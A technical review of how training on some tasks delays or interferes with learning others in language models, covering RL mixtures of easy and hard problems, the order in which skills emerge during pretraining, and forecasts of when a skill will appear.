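- With the related easy problem, the model learned the hard problem sooner than with the unrelated one, but progress was still slow. The paper contradicts itself on how this compares with training alone. Its main text describes a slight speed-up, but a figure caption says that the hard problem needed many more steps.

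This intervention includes two of the four training arms, B alone and B with A. The easy problems were equally difficult, so difficulty alone can't explain why one slowed the hard problem more than the other. But learning a hard problem begins with a lucky success, so when it starts can vary widely by chance, and two easy problems are too few to show that similarity caused the difference. The reward curves also don't show whether the easy and hard problems pushed shared weights in opposite directions.

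### What easy problems cost a larger set

Qu and colleagues then trained the model on 256 hard problems, with or without easy ones. They had chosen hard problems that the model failed in all 128 attempts, but in a later evaluation its average success rate on them was 0.57%, so at least some were solvable. Before training, the model solved the easy problems about 30% of the time.

Their remedy, Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE), gives the model the opening of a human-written solution and asks it to continue. They chose the shortest opening that led to at least one success, and included this guidance in half of the hard examples. The model was trained only to improve its own continuations, not to imitate the human text.

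The table shows success on the hard problems without guidance. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct.

| Training problems | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@1 with POPE | Pass@16 with POPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 13.6% | 32.9% | 15.5% | 42.5% |
| Hard and 256 easy | 8.2% | 23.8% | 14.3% | 38.9% |
| Hard and 1,000 easy | 2.2% | 25.1% | 14.0% | 36.4% |

Adding easy problems lowered success on the hard ones, but interference may not be the only reason. Hard problems made up half of the second mixture and about a fifth of the third, so the model probably practised them less. The learning curves are better evidence of interference. With 256 easy problems in the mixture, success on the hard ones at first rose faster than in training on hard problems alone, then levelled off at a lower value, whereas less practice would probably have slowed progress from the start.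 Adding easy problems that the model initially solved about 60% of the time left even more hard problems unsolved.

The remedy mainly acts on the second condition of ray interference by giving hard problems some reward from the beginning, much like raising B's starting success rate in the two-context model. It raised pass@1 by 1.9 percentage points without easy problems (first row) and by much more with them (11.8 points in the last row). One would expect this difference if easy problems hold back hard ones by keeping their reward low. However, POPE also raised the share of hard problems in the mixtures, from a fifth to a third in the last row, so some of the gain may come from more practice on them.

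Another experiment by Qu and colleagues helps explain why guided practice transfers to unguided attempts. When they told the model to continue from the guidance without restating or revisiting any of it, the model solved more of the guided problems but did worse on the unguided versions. They conclude that revisiting the early steps helps the model connect its own way of starting a problem with the continuation it has learned.

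Other ways of supplying reward worked less well. Fine-tuning on the full human solutions left pass@1 on the hard problems at 2.0%. Fine-tuning on the openings plus the model's own successful continuations raised it to 5.1%, but reinforcement learning afterwards solved hardly any more problems than ordinary reinforcement learning. *Learn Hard Problems During RL with Reference Guided Fine-tuning* (2026) also investigates whether targeted fine-tuning can help a model earn reward on unsolved problems, so these two failures may not extend to every form of fine-tuning.

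Easy problems also improved performance on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Training on hard problems alone gave a pass@1 of 49.6%, and adding 1,000 easy ones raised it to 61.9%. A mixture can thus improve a model's overall results while delaying its hardest skills.

### Problems that lose ground

In the two-context model, B gets worse before it improves. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, report a similar decline in language models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. They trained the models with GRPO on about 40,000 maths problems and tested them on four other sets. In the main runs, average pass@1 rose throughout training, but average pass@256 fell below the original model's after about 300 of the 500 steps and kept falling.

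On the Minerva test, for example, the pass@1 of the 7-billion-parameter model rose from 11.6% to 29.4%, while its pass@256 fell from 66.9% to 60.7%. The model had become much more reliable on some problems but could no longer solve some others even with 256 attempts. The decline was common, but pass@256 on the same test rose slightly for a model from the Llama family.

Nguyen and colleagues measured interference by collecting correct solutions written by the original model and recording how updates changed the probability of those solutions on problems outside the current batch. On average the probability fell, and the drops grew larger as training continued. Between checkpoints, larger drops were associated with larger losses in pass@128. The problems on which performance improved had correct solutions that were already likely under the original model, while those on which it declined had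 less likely ones.

These correlations fit winner-take-all learning, but a different process could also produce them. GRPO favours the most probable correct solution to each problem, which makes the model's answers less varied. A model that concentrates on one style of answer would score lower on pass@256 even if training on one problem never interfered with learning another. Its old solutions could also become less probable because it now writes equally good ones in another way.

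Minerva provides a clearer example of one group of problems affecting another. The original Qwen model could reason in either code or ordinary language. Ordinary language had the higher success rate on the training problems, and training made the model use it increasingly often. On Minerva, however, code had initially been more accurate, and as ordinary language replaced it, performance fell on the problems for which the model had used code.

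Nguyen and colleagues' remedy, SELF, trains only on problems that the model gets wrong when it always picks the most likely next token. It also penalises the model for making its original answers less probable. On Minerva, the 7-billion-parameter model trained with SELF reached 30.4% pass@1 and 71.7% pass@256, better than both the original model and the one trained with GRPO. Because SELF combines problem selection with a penalty, the improvement doesn't show how much harm the easy problems had done.

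None of these results measures onset, so they are not direct evidence of a gating delay, but a delay would be reasonable to expect. If the model's success rate on a problem falls from 1 in 100 attempts to 1 in 1,000, it will take longer to produce a useful group of eight attempts.

### Evidence that tasks coexist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) reach a seemingly opposite conclusion in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*. They compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on worked solutions by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on maths, science, code and logic, either one after another or mixed together. After four stages of SFT, accuracy on logic had fallen from 31% to 9%. After four stages of GRPO, it had risen to 43%, and accuracy in the other three domains had also improved.

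Zhu and colleagues also trained a separate copy of the model on each domain and compared the total changes to the weights. With GRPO, the cosines between the changes for different domains were around 0.00001. With supervised training, they were about 0.1 or more in magnitude, and some were negative. The supervised changes were more than 200 times as large.

Their explanation begins with the advantages, which add up to zero within each group of G answers. Suppose S_k is the gradient that would make answer k more likely, A_k is that answer's advantage, and S̄ is the average of the S_k. Then

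g = (1/G) Σ A_k S_k = (1/G) Σ A_k (S_k − S̄).

Anything the gradients of all the answers have in common therefore cancels, leaving only the differences between attempts. Zhu and colleagues argue that these differences are small and mostly unrelated across domains. They prove that the average dot product between two domains' gradients is at most V_i V_j, where V measures how much the attempts within a group differ. For supervised training, the corresponding limit depends on the full size of the gradients.

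The near-zero cosines are better evidence of little conflict than the small dot products, because cosines do not depend on the size of the gradients. A dot product can be small even when the conflict matters, since the gradients that produce progress may be just as small. The cosines are also roughly what chance would produce for unrelated changes to more than a billion weights.

Zhu and colleagues found exceptions. They trained another copy of the model on logic games such as Sudoku, then added its weight changes to those of the maths model. The merged model scored 4.0 percentage points lower on maths than the maths model, and 6.0 points lower on games than the games model. Merging games with code caused similar losses. They also found that sampling more varied answers improved the maths model on its own but, beyond a certain point, made the merged model worse. More varied attempts may therefore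 help a model solve a hard problem for the first time while increasing interference with other tasks.

### Why the two sides can both be right

The studies compare different tasks and measure different outcomes.

| Study | What shares the model | Success before training | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | Single maths problems | Near zero on hard ones, about 30% or 60% on easy ones | Progress on hard problems during joint training |
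| Nguyen and colleagues | Single maths problems | From rare to frequent | Problems solvable in many attempts |
| Zhu and colleagues | Four whole domains | 15% to 83% | Accuracy after separate stages or merging, and overlap in weight changes |

The low starting success rates matter most. B's rate of progress in joint training is

|g_B| (|g_B| + ρ|g_A|),

where ρ is the cosine between the gradients. If the gradients are equally large, a cosine of −0.001 costs B a tenth of a percent of its progress. If A's gradient is 1,000 times as large as B's, the same cosine stops B completely. A nearly unsolvable problem has almost no gradient of its own, so even tasks that look almost unrelated may push it backwards. None of the four domains began with such a low success rate. An average over a whole domain could also hide individual problems that declined.

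The order of training also matters. In the two-context model, A interferes most while the model is still learning it. Training the domains in separate stages prevents two tasks from competing in the same update, and the weight changes came from copies of the model that were each trained on a single domain. In Zhu and colleagues' first experiment, logic accuracy rose to 37% with mixed training and 43% with separate stages. They suggest that imbalanced gradients may explain the gap, as in the reinforcement learning runs of Wu and colleagues. When Zhu and colleagues trained all the weights instead of a small added set, the average difference between mixed and staged training was much smaller.

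A direct test would be to train the model on the hard problem together with an easy one that it already solves every time. With GRPO, all answers to the easy problem would earn the same reward, so its advantages and gradient would be zero. If ray interference causes the delay, the model should learn the hard problem about as early as when it trains on that problem alone, given the same number of attempts at it. If the delay remains, something other than the easy problem's gradient must be the cause.

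## The order in which language models acquire skills during pretraining

Groups that publish open language models often release checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Researchers can test each checkpoint on many tasks to find each task's onset. If one skill's plateau delays another skill, their onsets should be linked. But an ordinary pretraining run covers only one of the four training arms, B with A, so it can show that two skills emerge together without showing why.

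The total loss is of little use for determining the order in which a model acquires skills. Minniti and colleagues trained a network on 64 parity tasks that occurred at different frequencies. Each task's loss dropped sharply at its own time, but the weighted average of the losses fell smoothly.

### An order that different models share

Different language models learn skills in much the same order. *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models* (2021) compared small GPT-2 models that started from four different sets of weights. After 10,000 steps, their scores across grammatical phenomena were already highly correlated. *Language acquisition* (Evanson, 2023) also found a systematic order in 48 GPT-2 models. However, those models improved from the first training steps even on the tasks they learned last, rather than staying on a plateau until they had learned the earlier tasks.

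In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu and colleagues propose a stronger claim, the *implicit curriculum hypothesis*. It holds that skills emerge in a stable order across models, and that this order reflects how complex skills are built from simple ones. Of their 91 tasks, 53 are simple, such as copying a string or naming a country's capital, and 38 are composites that chain simple operations, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters from the OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia families.

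For each model, Liu and colleagues ranked tasks by when accuracy first passed 80%. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic and harder reasoning came last. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.81 across 45 pairs of models and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. The average fell to about 0.5 when they used relative thresholds instead of the fixed 80%.

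Part of this agreement comes from tasks that a model never learned, which the ranking ties for last. The rest could arise simply because some tasks are harder or appear less often in most collections of text.

### Composite tasks that come before their parts

Composites are a better place to look for links between skills, because the researchers know which operations each one contains. Liu and colleagues report that 54 of 76 composite tasks emerged no earlier than their component tasks. Another 19 emerged before one component, and 3 emerged before both. (The paper lists only 38 composites and does not explain the figure of 76.)

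The 54 cases are weak evidence that the components are prerequisites. Suppose a composite has two steps and a model performs each correctly 80% of the time, independently. It will get the composite right about 64% of the time, and it won't reach 80% until its accuracy on each step is about 89%. The composite would then emerge later even if learning the components did nothing to help the model learn it. Composites that reverse a word also usually stayed at zero accuracy throughout training, and a task that a model never learns can't emerge before its components.

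A component and its composite often crossed the threshold at the same checkpoint, because the checkpoints were roughly 20 billion tokens apart, or about 9,500 training steps for a Pythia model. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) reanalysed the accuracy curves that Liu and colleagues had released for four models. In the main set of tasks, components emerged no later than their composites in 63% to 69% of comparisons, depending on the threshold. When Wang left out these ties, the component came first in only 25% to 28%.

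Much of this apparently strong evidence against the hypothesis comes from how the tasks are scored. The exceptions were concentrated in simple extraction tasks, such as giving a first letter, that required a stricter answer format than the composite did. One OLMo-2 checkpoint scored 81% on giving a first letter in upper case but only 7% on giving a first letter. In the original study, all three composites that came before both of their components also involved the first-letter task. When Wang compared whole learning curves instead of threshold crossings, the component was ahead in 62% of cases.

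Some composites are also equivalent to a simple task. For example, lowercasing a single letter and then taking its first letter gives the same answer as lowercasing alone. Wang found six such composites among the 20 in the main set. Any difference in onset between one of these and its matching simple task comes from the choice of example prompts.

A few of the remaining exceptions could be genuine. Minniti and colleagues found with parities that a model can learn a composite task directly if it sees the whole task much more often than its parts. Liu and colleagues similarly allow that their dependencies describe how they built the tasks, and that models may compute the answers in another way.

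Wang also checked whether a composite's order relative to its own components is especially stable, by measuring how often two models ordered a pair of tasks the same way, judged by their whole learning curves. The models agreed on 91% of pairs of a composite and one of its components, 86% of pairs of a composite and a simple task it doesn't use, and 78% of pairs of unrelated simple tasks. Most of the stability therefore comes from composites being harder than simple tasks. After averaging over composites, the advantage for true components was only 3 percentage points, with a range that included zero.

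### Similar representations and similar learning curves

Liu and colleagues also tested whether tasks that a model represents in similar ways have similar learning curves. For most models, they represented each task by the model's average hidden state just before the answer, using only prompts that the model answered correctly. They then left out one composite task at a time and predicted its accuracy at each checkpoint from the accuracies of the other tasks, relying most on those with similar representations.

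The squared correlation between predicted and actual curves averaged 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. High values are easy to get on this measure, because most learning curves rise and any two rising curves are correlated. Predicted accuracy was off by an average of 7 to 20 percentage points. When Liu and colleagues predicted composite tasks from simple tasks alone, the error grew by an average of 13.5 points, although the squared correlation rose in two of the nine models. Composite tasks thus share something that their components lack, which again suggests that learning the components isn't enough to learn the composite.

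If two tasks depend on the same change in the shared trunk, they should have similar representations and improve together. If one task used a direction in the representation that the other needed, they might improve in turns instead. The results fit the first explanation better, but if each turn lasted only a few thousand steps, both tasks would improve between two checkpoints and appear to do so together. The method also needs the other tasks' scores from the same checkpoint, so it can estimate a missing learning curve but can't forecast future scores.

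### Random onset and a missing attention pattern

Each model in that study was trained only once, so the results can't show how much onsets vary by chance. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues measured this variation in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. They counted a skill as learned at the first checkpoint where the model's most likely next token was correct.

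In one test, the model is given a sequence of numbers, then the same sequence without its last number, and has to supply the missing number. Some of the smaller models never learned this. All ten models with 160 million and 410 million parameters did, but at very different times. Larger models learned it earlier on average. The other tests included continuing a numbered list and working out which of two people in a sentence received something.

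To find out what had changed at onset, the researchers took the first checkpoint that gave the right answer and the one before it, usually 1,000 steps earlier. They ran the prompt through the earlier checkpoint, keeping its weights but replacing the attention maps of up to 16 heads with those from the later one, a technique called *patching*. This recovered most of the difference in the probability of the correct answer. On the number sequence, two of the heads had changed from nearly uniform attention to useful patterns, with one attending to the previous token and the other to the number that the model had to copy.

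The earlier checkpoint could therefore use the right information once its attention was directed there. The new attention maps solve no other task, so they would probably not have been enough if the skill had also needed the result of an unsolved task, or if another task's features had blocked the later layers. The immediate bottleneck was within the skill itself, in an attention pattern that the model hadn't yet learned.

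Comparing the two checkpoints doesn't explain why the attention pattern took so long to form. They are close together, so the comparison shows what was missing at the end of the plateau but not what had delayed the pattern for the thousands of steps before. The heads could have been serving another task during that time. In the test with two people, one of the heads had attended mostly to the wrong name before it switched to the right one, so it had to unlearn a different pattern. The patched attention maps also come from a model that has solved the prompt, and a map that points at the token to be copied already contains much of the answer.

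Experiments on artificial data suggest that a model can be slow to find an attention pattern even when no other task interferes. Researchers trained a small transformer to predict changes in a row of coloured cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on nearby cells. With 512 cells in the row, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps. When they pushed its attention towards the relevant cells, it left the plateau after about 100 steps.

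In one experiment, a network was trained to produce 16 outputs, each the parity of three input bits. The loss on individual outputs dropped abruptly at different times, and the order changed with the random seed. The order in which skills suddenly appear within one run can therefore depend partly on chance.

### How a stable order can have random timing

These results can be consistent with an order that hardly changes between models if typical onsets are far apart compared with the random variation. Suppose each skill's onset varies independently between seeds with a standard deviation of 5,000 steps. Two skills whose average onsets are 20,000 steps apart would swap places in about one run in 400. If the averages were only 2,000 steps apart, they would swap in 39% of runs. A list that runs from copying to multi-step arithmetic contains many widely separated pairs, so its overall order can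 be stable even if neighbouring skills swap places.

The order also depends on how a skill is defined. Liu and colleagues measured accuracy over a set of questions, but Baherwani and colleagues mainly used single prompts and found that onset differed between prompts for the same task, which an average would hide. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, compared 50 Pythia runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes. Accuracy generally began to improve around step 1,000 regardless of seed, and only two runs had unusual final scores. But models with different seeds agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice questions. From step 10,000 to the end of training, their agreement stayed at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

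Model size accounts for some of the remaining difference. The smallest model Liu and colleagues tested had 410 million parameters, a size at which every seed learned the number-sequence task. Below that size, a single run can be misleading. Zhao and colleagues trained small models on addition and tested them on longer numbers than those in the training data. Depending on which seed they followed across model sizes, the same skill seemed to appear suddenly or improve smoothly.

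Training with several random seeds allows a better test for a delay than comparing average onsets. If skill A's plateau controls when the model learns skill B, B should come late in the runs where A comes late, and the gap between their onsets should vary less than B's onset does. With ten runs, the correlation between the two onsets must exceed about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level. A strong correlation could still come from a change in the shared trunk that both skills need, so the test is better at ruling out a delay than at proving one.

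### Removing copying from pretraining

Induction heads, which copy from earlier in the text, form suddenly and early in most language models. Many kinds of in-context learning appear at about the same time, so researchers had suggested that they depend on these heads. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) came close to removing the copying task from real pretraining. They trained two billion-parameter models on the same text, but for one model they ignored the loss on every token that it could have predicted by copying after a repeated pair of tokens. This removed 31.7% of the training signal.

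The change greatly weakened copying. At step 5,000, the altered model correctly completed 13.3% of repeated random sequences, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens removed at random, scored 93.5%, so the loss of copying came from which tokens were removed, not how many.

The researchers then tested 34 tasks in which the model must produce an answer instead of copying it. For example, after seeing Greece paired with Athens and China with Beijing, it must pair Egypt with Cairo. When the examples in the prompt never contained the correct answer, both models began to improve at similar times. At the end, the altered model averaged 22.1% and the ordinary one 15.1%.

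In terms of the four training arms, copying is A and the tasks that need a new answer are B. Weakening A didn't make the model learn B noticeably earlier or later, so the gating delay was close to zero and strong copying wasn't a prerequisite for B. Checkpoints every 100 steps made this comparison much finer than the one across model families. The ordinary model's lower final score is harder to interpret, because an answer copied from the examples is always wrong when the correct one isn't among them. A model that tends to copy can therefore score lower even if it has learned the task equally well.

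The experiment is a limited test of whether a plateau in one skill delays others. The altered model could still copy to some extent, and the removed tokens may have carried useful signal for other tasks. Most of the results come from one seed, although two extra seeds and a model with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends. The copying plateau also ends early in ordinary training, so it had little time to delay other skills. A plateau that lasts for most of pretraining could have a larger effect.

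### Why released checkpoints can't identify the cause

Without such an intervention, onset times leave too many explanations open. Wang shows why with a simple learning curve, in which a task's error after x units of training is

L(x) = L_∞ + Cx^(−α).

L_∞ is the error at which the task levels off, C sets the overall size of the remaining error and α sets how quickly that error falls. If the task counts as learned at an error of ε, its onset is

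x = (C / (ε − L_∞))^(1/α).

If C is 2, α is 0.5, L_∞ is 0 and ε is 0.2, the onset is at 100. It moves to 400 if C doubles, if the error levels off at 0.1 instead of 0, or if α falls to about 0.38. Interference from another task could change any of these three quantities, but so could a different tokeniser, a change in the data or a stricter answer format. A recorded onset of 400 therefore doesn't show which quantity changed or why.

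Differences between the four runs in Wang's reanalysis can't be traced to a single cause, because the runs varied in model size, training data, training recipe and checkpoint spacing all at once. Wang concludes that such training records can't identify which mechanism produced the order in which a model acquired its skills, and proposes a two-stage controlled test.

The first stage uses a small system in which researchers know every direction the task requires, how much each one matters, and which ones the system has learned. Suppose six directions account for 30%, 25%, 20%, 15%, 6% and 4% of the error. A system that has learned the first, second and sixth still has 41% of the error. One that has learned the first, third and fourth has only 35%, although it has skipped the second most important direction. Total error can therefore be low even when an important direction is missing. If a stuck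 task blocked a direction that another task needed, the other task could show this pattern, learning less important directions before the blocked one.

In the second stage, researchers would train at least two combinations of architecture and optimiser on two families of tasks, chosen so that each combination should outperform the other on one family. They would keep the examples, evaluation and amount of data the same, repeat the runs with several seeds, and measure the representations before looking at the loss curves. Measurements from smaller training budgets would then have to predict results at larger ones. The prediction would fail if the advantage didn't switch between families as expected.

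Wang designed this test to explain why learning systems improve at different rates, so it would not by itself reveal a gating delay. To detect one, researchers would also have to remove A, or solve it in advance, and use closely spaced checkpoints to record when the model starts to learn B. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a way to screen many pairs of tasks with less compute. The method continues a model's pretraining several times, each time replacing about 1% of the data with material for one experiment, and then measures every experiment's outcome. Language-modelling benchmarks affected one another under this procedure, but the study's own controlled experiments showed no sign of doing so.

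The procedure measures final outcomes, so it would miss a task that was learned late but caught up. It could serve as a first search for delays if researchers started from a checkpoint at which the model has learned neither task and recorded when it begins to learn each one. Artificial tasks like those that Huang and colleagues injected into OLMo would suit this search, because researchers can control exactly how often the model sees them. They could then run all four training arms on any pair that showed a delay.

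## Forecasting when a skill will appear

Released checkpoints can show when a model learned a skill, but only afterwards. A forecast has to predict when the skill will appear, using measurements from a model that can't yet do the task. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) did this for small transformers learning to copy. But if one task can delay another, a forecast that works for one mixture of tasks may fail for a different mixture.

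### A forecast from the previous-token head

The skill was induction, or continuing a repeated passage the way it continued earlier in the text. If "Marta Quill" has already appeared, for example, the model completes a second "Marta" with "Quill". An induction head does the copying, but it relies on a *previous-token head* in an earlier layer, which adds to each token's hidden state a record of the token before it. The hidden state at "Quill" therefore records that "Marta" came before it, and the induction head uses that record to find "Quill". The previous-token head tends to form before the model can copy, so its formation is a *precursor*, an internal change that comes before a skill.

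Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages. The runs differed only in their random seed. The forecaster raised an alarm when a head in the first layer scored at least 0.10 for attention to the previous token. Onset was the step at which the model's advantage in predicting repeated sequences reached 2 nats at two measurements in a row. An advantage of 2 nats is roughly a sevenfold increase in the probability of the right token.

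Onsets ranged from step 5,650 to step 7,400. Models with earlier alarms also tended to learn the skill earlier (rank correlation 0.977), and the alarm came a median of 975 steps before onset. Howe used half of the runs to set a forecast interval of 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and all 15 onsets in the other half fell within it. The alarm thus narrowed the uncertainty from 1,750 steps to 300.

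A threshold on the training loss, chosen with hindsight, ranked the runs equally well, but it gave a median warning of only 50 steps, and by then the model was already learning to copy. Slight early improvements in copying had almost no relation to the time of onset (−0.03).

For the blind tests, Howe fixed the forecasting rule in a public record and then applied it to new runs with different settings.

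| What changed | Forecast onset | Onsets inside the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Wider model, fewer repetitions | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 10 of 10 |
| New artificial language | 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm | 9 of 10 |
| New learning rate | 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm step | 5 of 5 |

The last test used a different rule, forecasting onset as a multiple of the alarm step, because halving the learning rate or the batch size had more than doubled the gap between alarm and onset. The alarm came at a steadier fraction of the time to onset, with a median of 84% and a range of 74% to 90% across 80 runs. The best single forecast of onset is therefore 1.19 times the alarm step.

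The second rule is much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, its interval runs from about 6,100 to 7,500, nearly as wide as the whole range of onsets in the original 30 runs. The five successes show that the rule works at a new learning rate, but not that it can distinguish between seeds. The ratio of onset step to alarm step may vary less than the interval suggests, since it was between 1.16 and 1.23 in all five runs.

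*The Kinetics of Training* (Dong, 2026) found a similar ratio in real language models. In five Pythia models, induction appeared at about 1.24 times the step at which the previous-token head formed. Dong used this ratio to predict when induction would appear in six other Pythia models, with a median error of 5%. However, Howe checked five Pythia models and found that induction appeared at about 2.1 billion tokens in all of them, so guessing that figure every time might have been nearly as accurate.

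Settings such as batch size and context length explain much of the variation in onset between training set-ups. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, predictions from a formula using only those two settings correlated at 0.986 with the observed onsets. But the formula predicts the same onset for every seed. Howe's forecasts are useful because they distinguish between runs with identical settings.

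### False alarms and changes to training

A forecasting method must also avoid false alarms. To test this, Howe trained 15 models that could not learn induction. Ten were trained on the same language without repeated passages, and five had only one layer. None triggered an alarm. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form even without repetition, but in this language the current token alone determined the probabilities for the next one, so attending to the previous token did not help.

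Howe then designed a language in which the previous token did help to predict the next. In all ten runs without repeated passages, the previous-token head, a precursor to induction, formed between steps 650 and 4,400 because it helped with this different task. Induction did not form in any of them.

The revised forecaster raised an alarm only when the previous-token head and a slight improvement in copying appeared in the same measurement. It raised no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten runs where the network learned induction, it ranked the onsets in the correct order and gave a median warning of 1,900 steps.

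Forecasts of grokking were less robust. Howe studied 466 runs in which small networks learned modular arithmetic or handwritten digits. For the digits, the best forecaster combined several measurements and gave a median warning of 10,400 steps, about 60% of the wait. Howe then fitted forecasters on ordinary runs only and tested them on runs where training was altered by fixing the size of the weights or adding a second loss. The combined forecaster became unreliable, and one based on weight size alone gave no warning. The changes had disrupted the measurements that suppressed false alarms in ordinary training.

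A simpler measurement of what the network represented still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning in the altered runs, but it was prone to false alarms. On modular arithmetic, no forecaster kept false alarms below 5%, because some networks that never generalised showed more signs of progress than those that did. Howe also abandoned a signal that had appeared to give 34,200 steps of warning, after new runs showed that it mainly detected the change to training rather than the approach of grokking.

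A second loss resembles a second task, so these failures are a reason to expect similar ones when the mixture of tasks changes. They don't test this directly, because some of the altered runs involved only the size of the weights.

### Geometric signs of a coming skill

Many skills have no known precursor circuit, so researchers have looked for more general signs. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, trained transformers of six sizes on eight tasks at once, ranging from copying to multiplication. For each task, Billa measured how many dimensions the hidden states effectively used. The measure, called RankMe, starts from the singular values of the hidden states, which describe how much they vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives a share p, and

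RankMe = exp(−Σ p ln p).

Ten equal shares give a RankMe of 10, while shares of 90% and 10% give only 1.4.

RankMe dropped sharply for every task within roughly the first 1,000 steps and then recovered. The models learned addition, modular arithmetic and multiplication, which Billa classes as hard, only after this drop. Billa concludes that RankMe signals that a hard skill is coming, but not when it will appear relative to other tasks. Early RankMe correctly ordered a hard task and an easy one 93% of the time, but did no better than chance for two tasks of the same class.

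The first half of that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The hard tasks are the ones that took thousands of steps to learn, and the collapse happens near the start for every task, so it could hardly have come later than the skill. Billa also had no runs in which a skill was deliberately blocked. There were two accidental ones, however:

- The smallest model never reached 50% accuracy on two-digit multiplication, although its hidden states collapsed for every type of task.
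- On a logical deduction task, the hidden states of two Pythia models collapsed by step 32 and recovered by step 1,000. The model with 2.8 billion parameters was at zero accuracy until step 10,000 and reached 50% at the end of training. The one with 410 million parameters peaked at 28% and then fell to 4%.

The same early pattern came before both success and failure. Billa puts the gap between the collapse and the skill's appearance in the larger Pythia model at about 49,000 steps, so the collapse is too vague a warning to use for scheduling.

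Coupling between tasks might explain why RankMe can't predict the order in which the hard tasks are learned, but chance is a simpler explanation. At the middle level of difficulty, the smallest model learned addition at step 5,700, modular arithmetic at 6,500 and multiplication at 6,900. Onsets of hard tasks typically varied by 300 to 3,600 steps between seeds, so the order could easily change from one run to the next. The experiment also couldn't test for coupling, because all eight tasks were always trained together.

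Another sign comes from the loss surface. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, updated a network on the same two batches in both orders and measured how far apart the results were. The difference is small where the loss surface is nearly flat and grows with its curvature. Xu tested this on SCAN, where a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and on a task of tracking how deeply brackets are nested. The difference rose before the network generalised in every run where Xu could date both events.

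The warning was not a constant proportion of the time to onset. Xu's formula for SCAN gives its length as 0.149t^1.18 steps, where t is the step at which the skill appears. The signal therefore comes 43% of the way to an onset at step 1,700, but only 22% of the way to one at step 10,000. For onsets after about step 39,000, the formula would place the signal before the start of training, so it can't hold for very slow runs. Howe's 84% is therefore specific to one precursor and one skill. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) likewise reports that, in three models of about a billion parameters, the lead of a different geometric signal varied with the data, architecture and checkpoint spacing.

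### How the rest of the mixture changes onset

Two tasks are *coupled* if training on one changes when the network learns the other. Dong tested this in a small transformer by keeping the target, a parity task, fixed and changing only the training material mixed with it.

- Random tokens had no effect. The model learned the target equally soon over an eightfold range of dilution.
- A single copying task had a small effect. Cutting the target's share tenfold would lengthen the wait by a factor of about 1.7 on Dong's fitted curve. With moderate dilution, the model even learned the target sooner than with none, apparently because it could reuse a head that had formed for copying.
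- A set of 24 copying tasks, more than the model had attention heads, had a large effect. The same tenfold cut would lengthen the wait by a factor of 3.5 at mild dilution and 47 at strong dilution.

At any given share, the model saw the target equally often in all three versions, so the difference came from what else it was trained on. Dong's explanation is that the single copying task stopped competing once the model had learned it, within about 100 steps, while the model always had something left to learn from the set of 24. This resembles the idea that an unsolved task can delay another. But 24 tasks also occupy more heads than one task does, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of unfinished learning from that of limited capacity.

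With the 24 tasks, the timing also became erratic. When the target made up 0.5% of the data, some models learned it after 3,800 to 6,900 steps and others after 83,000 to 159,000. One model learned it and then lost it, and another still hadn't learned it after 200,000 steps. A forecast interval a few hundred steps wide would be useless unless the precursor also split into two groups.

In a second experiment, Dong trained a small Pythia model on ordinary text before adding the repeated passages that teach induction. When the passages were included from the start, induction appeared after about 500 steps. When they were added after 600 steps of ordinary text, it took about 1,100 steps to appear, and when they were added after 3,600, it did not appear within another 4,400. The previous-token head, a precursor of induction, kept growing stronger throughout the training on ordinary text. Someone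 forecasting from that head alone would have expected induction to appear early, even though it was becoming harder to learn.

The model had few uncommitted heads left because its heads had settled into attention patterns that suited ordinary text. All six models learned induction when Dong reset only the weights that determine where heads attend, but none did when Dong instead reset the weights that determine what heads pass on. The problem did not show in the validation loss, which had fallen smoothly throughout.

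### What coupling would do to a forecast

No known study has fitted a forecast of when a skill will appear using one mixture of separate tasks, then tested that forecast after adding or removing a task. The consequences below are therefore inferences.

Suppose the precursor forms at step 5,500 in the original training mixture and the skill appears at step 6,550, as Howe's factor of 1.19 predicts. The step numbers are invented. A new task, A, is then added to the mixture.

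| Effect of task A | Precursor forms | Forecast onset | Actual onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,500 | 6,550 | 6,550 |
| Both stages take 1.5 times as long | 8,250 | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Precursor forms 3,000 steps later | 8,500 | 10,100 | 9,550 |
| Only the last stage takes 3,000 steps longer | 5,500 | 6,550 | 9,550 |
| Precursor forms early because A needs it | 2,000 | 2,400 | 6,550 |

The forecast still holds if A slows everything equally, as a lower learning rate roughly does. It is slightly late if A delays only the precursor, though the onset still falls inside Howe's wider interval. It fails badly in the fourth row, which resembles Dong's experiment with ordinary text, and in the fifth, which resembles the language that produced ten false alarms out of ten. Waiting for early signs of copying would prevent the error in the fifth row, but would help in the fourth only if A also delayed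 those signs.

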